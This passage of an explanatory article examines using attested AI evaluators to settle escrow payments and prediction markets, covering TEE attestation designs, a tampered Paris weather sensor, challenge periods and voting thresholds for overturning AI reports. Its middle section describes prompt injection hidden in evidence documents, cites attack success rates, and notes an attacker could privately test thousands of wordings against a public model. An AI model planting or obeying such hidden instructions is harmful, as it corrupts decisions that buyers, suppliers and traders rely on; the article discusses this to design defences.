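*Attestable Audits* comes closer to a decision record. A TEE first runs a safety test on a model and publishes the score in a log. When a user later asks a question, a new attestation links the model's hash, the question, the answer and the score. The provider can keep the weights secret, and the auditor can keep the test secret so that the provider can't prepare for it. An escrow could use this to show that a model with secret weights had passed a test on past shipping disputes. Schnabl and colleagues' published protocols leave out replay prevention and key replacement, which a real system would need.

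Chainlink's *CResolver* is a prototype for prediction markets. Several AI agents research a question, a program challenges them to defend their evidence, and at least two out of three must agree before the network writes a signed result to the contract. That program runs in a TEE, but the agents run on Cloudflare's ordinary cloud service, so the signature doesn't establish which model or prompt each agent used.

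| Design | Who compares the values | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's PCC | The user's device | Whether Apple has approved harmful software |
| *Attestable Audits* | The user, with the help of a public log | Replayed answers, and whether the test suits the task |
| 0G | The router, or a customer who repeats the check | The weights of closed models |
| *CResolver* | Chainlink's network and the contract | Each agent's model and prompt |
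| Base | A smart contract | Nothing about AI, since it only recalculates transactions |

For closed models, 0G verifies that a request went to the model's official service. This rules out a dishonest reseller, but the owner could still substitute a different model. PCC deletes each request after answering to protect the user's privacy, which limits its use for an escrow because the buyer and supplier need to keep the evidence and record in case of a dispute.

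## What can stop a wrong decision that passes every check?

The supplier may receive $1 million for goods that are still at sea, even when a complete decision record shows that the agreed model read the agreed documents on an approved machine. Somebody may have falsified the port's register before the resolver fetched it, or the model may have obeyed an instruction that somebody hid in a document. The model may also have made a mistake, or the parties may have written a rule that gives the wrong answer. In all four cases every program, model and key is genuine, and re-running the model on the same documents will usually repeat the error.

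### The Paris temperature sensor

In April 2026, traders on Polymarket could bet on the day's highest temperature in Paris, as recorded by a single weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the station's readings jumped unexpectedly on the evenings of 6 and 15 April. On 15 April, the recorded temperature had fallen from 18.8°C to 16.9°C when it rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, while the humidity plunged. Traders bet about $1.4 million on the contracts for those two days.

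One trader made $21,398 in profit on a $119 bet, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The trader later deleted the account. No other station in the area recorded the jump. France's weather service told DL News that it had complained to the police because of the data and physical findings on one of its instruments. Forum users suspected a hairdryer or a lighter, but investigators had not confirmed a method when these reports appeared.

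Attestation would not have helped, because an attested evaluator would still have read 21.9°C in the official record, and every hash in its decision record would have matched. Using the median of three stations would have made the attack harder. One false reading can't push the median outside the range of the two genuine ones, so the attacker would have had to reach a second sensor. Polymarket instead switched to a station at Le Bourget airport on 19 April, so the market still depended on one site.

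Three sources are no better than one if they all get their data from the same place. If the shipping line's tracking page copies its arrival dates from the port's register, one false entry in the register makes two of the escrow's three sources wrong. The buyer and supplier should find out where each source gets its information before they name it in the agreement.

### Instructions hidden in the evidence

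A *prompt injection* is an instruction that an outsider places in material a model will read, in the hope that the model will follow it. A dishonest supplier might put one in a remarks field that the warehouse copies into its log. The supplier doesn't have to break into anything, and the prompt hash still matches because the instruction is in the evidence rather than in the prompt.

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured how a hidden instruction changed the scores that 12 models gave scientific papers, a task similar to the evaluator's. Each model reviewed 898 conference papers twice, once as submitted and once with a hidden sentence asking for a positive review. People who opened the altered paper saw only a harmless notice. Among papers that originally scored below 8 out of 10, the sentence raised 70.9% to 8 or higher when Google's Gemini-3-Flash was the reviewer,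 but only 1.8% when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was. Li and colleagues used a simple instruction and tested no defences, so their figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often an attack on a real pipeline would succeed.

More determined attackers still succeed against strong models. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models have improved since, but *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks succeeded more often as the attacking AI became more capable, even against the most robust models tested. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 were especially vulnerable.

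That is awkward for the escrow, which needs a public model so that both parties can repeat the run. A public model at temperature zero also lets a dishonest supplier try thousands of wordings privately and submit only one that works. The parties could add a second model, drawn at random from an agreed list after the documents are in, and hold the payment if the two disagree. The supplier would then need a wording that fools every model on the list.

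Some manipulation contains no instruction, so a filter that searches for hidden commands would miss it. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an experiment that changed only how papers presented their results, not the scientific evidence. The rewriting succeeded in 75.1% of cases and raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10. The escrow is less exposed to this, because ordinary code can copy the arrival date and container number from the register without the free text.

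The agreed prompt can also affect how well the judge resists attacks. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark in which the choice of prompt template alone changed a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. The parties should test the prompt against attacks before they fix its hash in the contract.

### Honest mistakes and badly written rules

Adding more models catches fewer honest mistakes than it would if different models didn't tend to get the same questions wrong. In Kota's test on Kalshi questions, when DeepSeek V3 was wrong, Llama 3.3 was also wrong 77% of the time. Both were wrong on about 13.5% of the questions, compared with about 3.3% if their mistakes had been independent. When the models debated, accuracy fell to about 76%, which Kota attributes to models dropping correct answers after others confidently disagreed. It is safer to have the models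 answer separately and a person settle their disagreements.

Even a perfect evaluator can make the wrong decision if the rule is badly written. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* describes a contract on when the US government shutdown of 2025 would end, as shown on one agency's website. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency didn't update the page until the next day, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. Similarly, in the escrow, a ship that docks at 23:00 on 1 June may not appear in the port's register until 2 June. The rule has to state which of those times counts, in which time zone, and whether "arrived" means docked, unloaded or cleared by customs.

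The rule should also cover false or conflicting sources. Traders bet more than $6 million on Venezuela's presidential election, and then the government declared one winner while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Similarly, if the rule for the Paris contracts depends only on the highest temperature that a station recorded, a reading from a heated sensor counts as correct. A third outcome besides "pay" and "refund" would let the system refer a case to a person when the evidence can't support a verdict.

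### Limits on what one decision can do

The executor can limit the damage from a wrong decision even after the signer has approved it, as a cap would have done at Resolv. Such limits don't require anyone to know why the decision is wrong.

*Accord* (2026), a design for settling blockchain disputes by jury, offers a way to choose a *cap on the amount*. The value in dispute should stay below the cost of acquiring a majority of the voting stake or bribing jurors, whichever is cheaper. The same reasoning applies to the cost of corrupting evidence. If the forum users were right about the hairdryer, $1.4 million in bets depended on a sensor that somebody could corrupt for almost nothing. The cap has to cover everything that relies on one source, because an attacker could profit as much from a hundred small contracts as from one large one.

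The escrow can't cap its payment below $1 million, since an honest supplier is owed the full sum, but it can pay in instalments, for example $200,000 a day for five days. If the buyer discovers after the second payment that the ship is still at sea, stopping the rest saves $600,000. A *rate limit* restricts the number of decisions instead. A service that normally settles ten shipments a day could require a person's approval for the eleventh. This would slow only an intruder who forges decisions in bulk.

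A *delay* gives whoever is watching time to *pause* the payment. The Paris market kept using the airport station for 13 days after the first suspicious jump. A pause on contracts that used that station would have protected the people who bet on 15 April.

A *challenge period* combines a delay with a formal way to object. In the UMA system that Polymarket uses, anyone can propose an outcome by putting down a deposit, and the proposal stands unless someone disputes it within a set period of two hours to two days. Kota reports that people dispute only about 1.5% of proposals. Token holders vote on disputed proposals, which takes another 48 to 96 hours.

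### Treating an attested result as provisional

Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, combine attestation with a challenge period, so that a forged attestation isn't enough to settle a large payment:

1. A provider runs the model in a TEE and publishes the answer with an attestation that covers hashes of the question and answer. The user can check this in about half a second and treat the answer as provisional.
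2. As in EigenAI, anyone can re-run the model during the challenge period and dispute the answer, here by putting down a deposit.
3. Instead of leaving the dispute to a committee, the two sides narrow it to one layer of the model and then to a single calculation, which the blockchain performs itself.
4. The system also picks up to about 1% of cases at random and demands a zero-knowledge proof.

A chatbot can use the provisional answer immediately, while a large payment waits until the period ends or a proof arrives. Chan and colleagues calculate the chance of catching a false answer as

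1 − (1 − ρ)(1 − w),

where ρ is the chance of a random proof and w is the chance that a watcher re-runs the model. With ρ at 1% and w at 90%, the result is 90.1%. If nobody watches, it is 1%. Almost all of the protection therefore comes from the watchers.

The design costs about $0.07 per question in simulations, compared with about $45 when every answer requires a proof. Chan and colleagues suggest demanding a proof for every high-value answer, but that is practical only for models much smaller than one would want for an escrow.

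This kind of challenge tests only the calculation, not the evidence. A watcher who re-ran the Paris question would also have read 21.9°C. The escrow therefore needs to allow a second kind of challenge, in which a party argues that a document is false, contains an instruction or doesn't meet the rule. People have to judge these challenges because a blockchain can't settle them by arithmetic.

### An AI report that voters can overturn

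If people can overrule the AI model, the designers have to decide how many must agree. UMA requires a simple majority of votes, weighted by the tokens each voter holds. Gensyn cites a May 2026 *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found nine wallets controlled nearly half the voting power in Polymarket disputes. In more than 300 disputes over the past year, a voter had money on the market they were judging.

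Gensyn proposes that an AI model report first and that voters need a large majority to overturn its report. Let ε be the chance the report is wrong and α the share of votes needed to overturn it. Suppose an attacker controls some of the votes and everyone else votes for the truth.

- If the report is right, the attacker has to overturn it, which takes a share α of the votes.
- If the report is wrong, the attacker only has to block its correction, which takes just over 1 − α.

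Gensyn defines *vulnerability* by multiplying the ease of each attack by the chance that the opportunity arises, and taking the larger result:

max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα}.

This is an index of exposure, and shouldn't be read as the probability that an attack succeeds. With an error rate of 5%, it gives:

| Share needed to overturn (α) | Exposure when the report is right | Exposure when the report is wrong | Vulnerability |
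|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% |
| 80% | 19% | 4% | 19% |
| 95% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 4.75% |
| 99% | 0.95% | 4.95% | 4.95% |

The best threshold is the one that makes the two exposures equal, which is 1 − ε, or 95%.

This result holds only if nobody with a stake can influence the report. If an attacker can manipulate it, they will choose whichever kind of report is easier to exploit, and the vulnerability becomes the larger of α and 1 − α. The designers' best threshold is then 50%, which leaves a vulnerability of 50%.

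### What a compromised evaluator does to the threshold

A 95% threshold becomes dangerous if an intruder controls the evaluator. Suppose the goods are at sea and the intruder forces the report "arrived". For this decision, the chance that the report is wrong is no longer 5% but 100%. If the attacker holds a share q of the votes, honest voters have 1 − q, and they fail to correct the report when

1 − q < 95%, which means q > 5%.

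An attacker needs just over 5% of the votes if the evaluator wrongly reports that the goods arrived, but 95% if it correctly reports that they did not. This follows from Gensyn's formula, in which setting ε to 100% and α to 95% gives a vulnerability of 95%. Under a simple majority, the attacker would need about half the votes in either case. The high threshold is therefore safe only if other measures ensure the evaluator's integrity.

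If the escrow used 20 arbitrators instead of token holders, 19 would have to agree to correct the report, so an attacker could protect a false one by bribing two. Nine wallets hold nearly half of UMA's voting power, an average of more than 5% each, so the largest could probably block a correction alone. A correction could also fail without any attacker if slightly more than one voter in 20 honestly believed the false report.

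An attacker can also force a false report by heating a sensor or injecting an instruction, without breaking into the evaluator or changing the model's weights or prompt. Gensyn treats robust data sources as a separate requirement and leaves the details to later work. It also warns that models make predictable mistakes, so a trader who has studied the chosen model could bet on questions it tends to get wrong.

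### Could the threshold adapt?

One option is to lower the threshold for overturning a report from 95% to 50% of votes whenever the evaluator's attestation is missing or disputed. An intruder who runs an altered evaluator and can't produce a valid attestation would then need about half the votes to protect a false report. But an attacker who wants to overturn a true report would have a reason to take the verifier offline. The contract should therefore lower the threshold only for reasons that outsiders can check, such as a re-run with a different verdict or a conflict between the named sources. Those two triggers also cover some cases of forged attestation or false evidence.

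Gensyn suggests setting the threshold for each question from the model's own estimate of its chance of error. An estimate of 30% would give a threshold of 70%, and an estimate of 1% would give 99%. An intruder at the evaluator could attach an estimate of 1% to a false report, and would then need just over 1% of the votes to protect it. Gensyn therefore requires that nobody with a stake be able to influence the estimate. A fixed maximum threshold would limit the damage if somebody did.

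The escrow could also make it easier to stop a payment than to reverse a verdict. Suppose reversing a report takes 95% of the votes, but 30% can freeze the money and send the case to an outside arbitrator. An attacker protecting a false report would need more than 70% of the votes to prevent a freeze. However, anyone with 30% could delay a correct payment, though they couldn't redirect it. For a $1 million shipment, this is probably the best of the three options.

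### What waiting and human review cost

UMA's longest challenge period and longest vote add up to six days. At 5% annual interest, waiting six days for $1 million costs a supplier about $820. That is cheap protection for a large company, but a small supplier may need the money to pay wages, and a family with a flooded house may need an insurance payment at once. A pipeline can make small payments immediately and hold only the large ones.

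Human review costs more as the number of cases grows. In *Accord*'s example, a dispute over 2,000 digital dollars costs 20 to file, with three jurors at 5 each. Kota's rule of automating only unanimous, confident answers would leave about 630 of the 1,189 questions to people, and 2.13% of the automated answers were still wrong. At that error rate, the expected loss on a $2,000 payment is about $43, so a $20 review is worthwhile only if it catches about half the mistakes. On a $1 million payment, the expected loss is about $21,300, which justifies several hours of an expert's time even when every model agrees.

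Reviewers need to look at the evidence themselves, because if they read only the evaluator's summary, they may approve the error it contains. A person who opened one of Li and colleagues' altered papers would not have been influenced by the hidden sentence, but would not have noticed it either. To check the shipment, a reviewer could telephone the port or look up the ship's position with a service that the agreement doesn't name. Attackers can also bribe or threaten reviewers, so the escrow should choose reviewers by lot after a dispute begins and keep their names private until they have decided.
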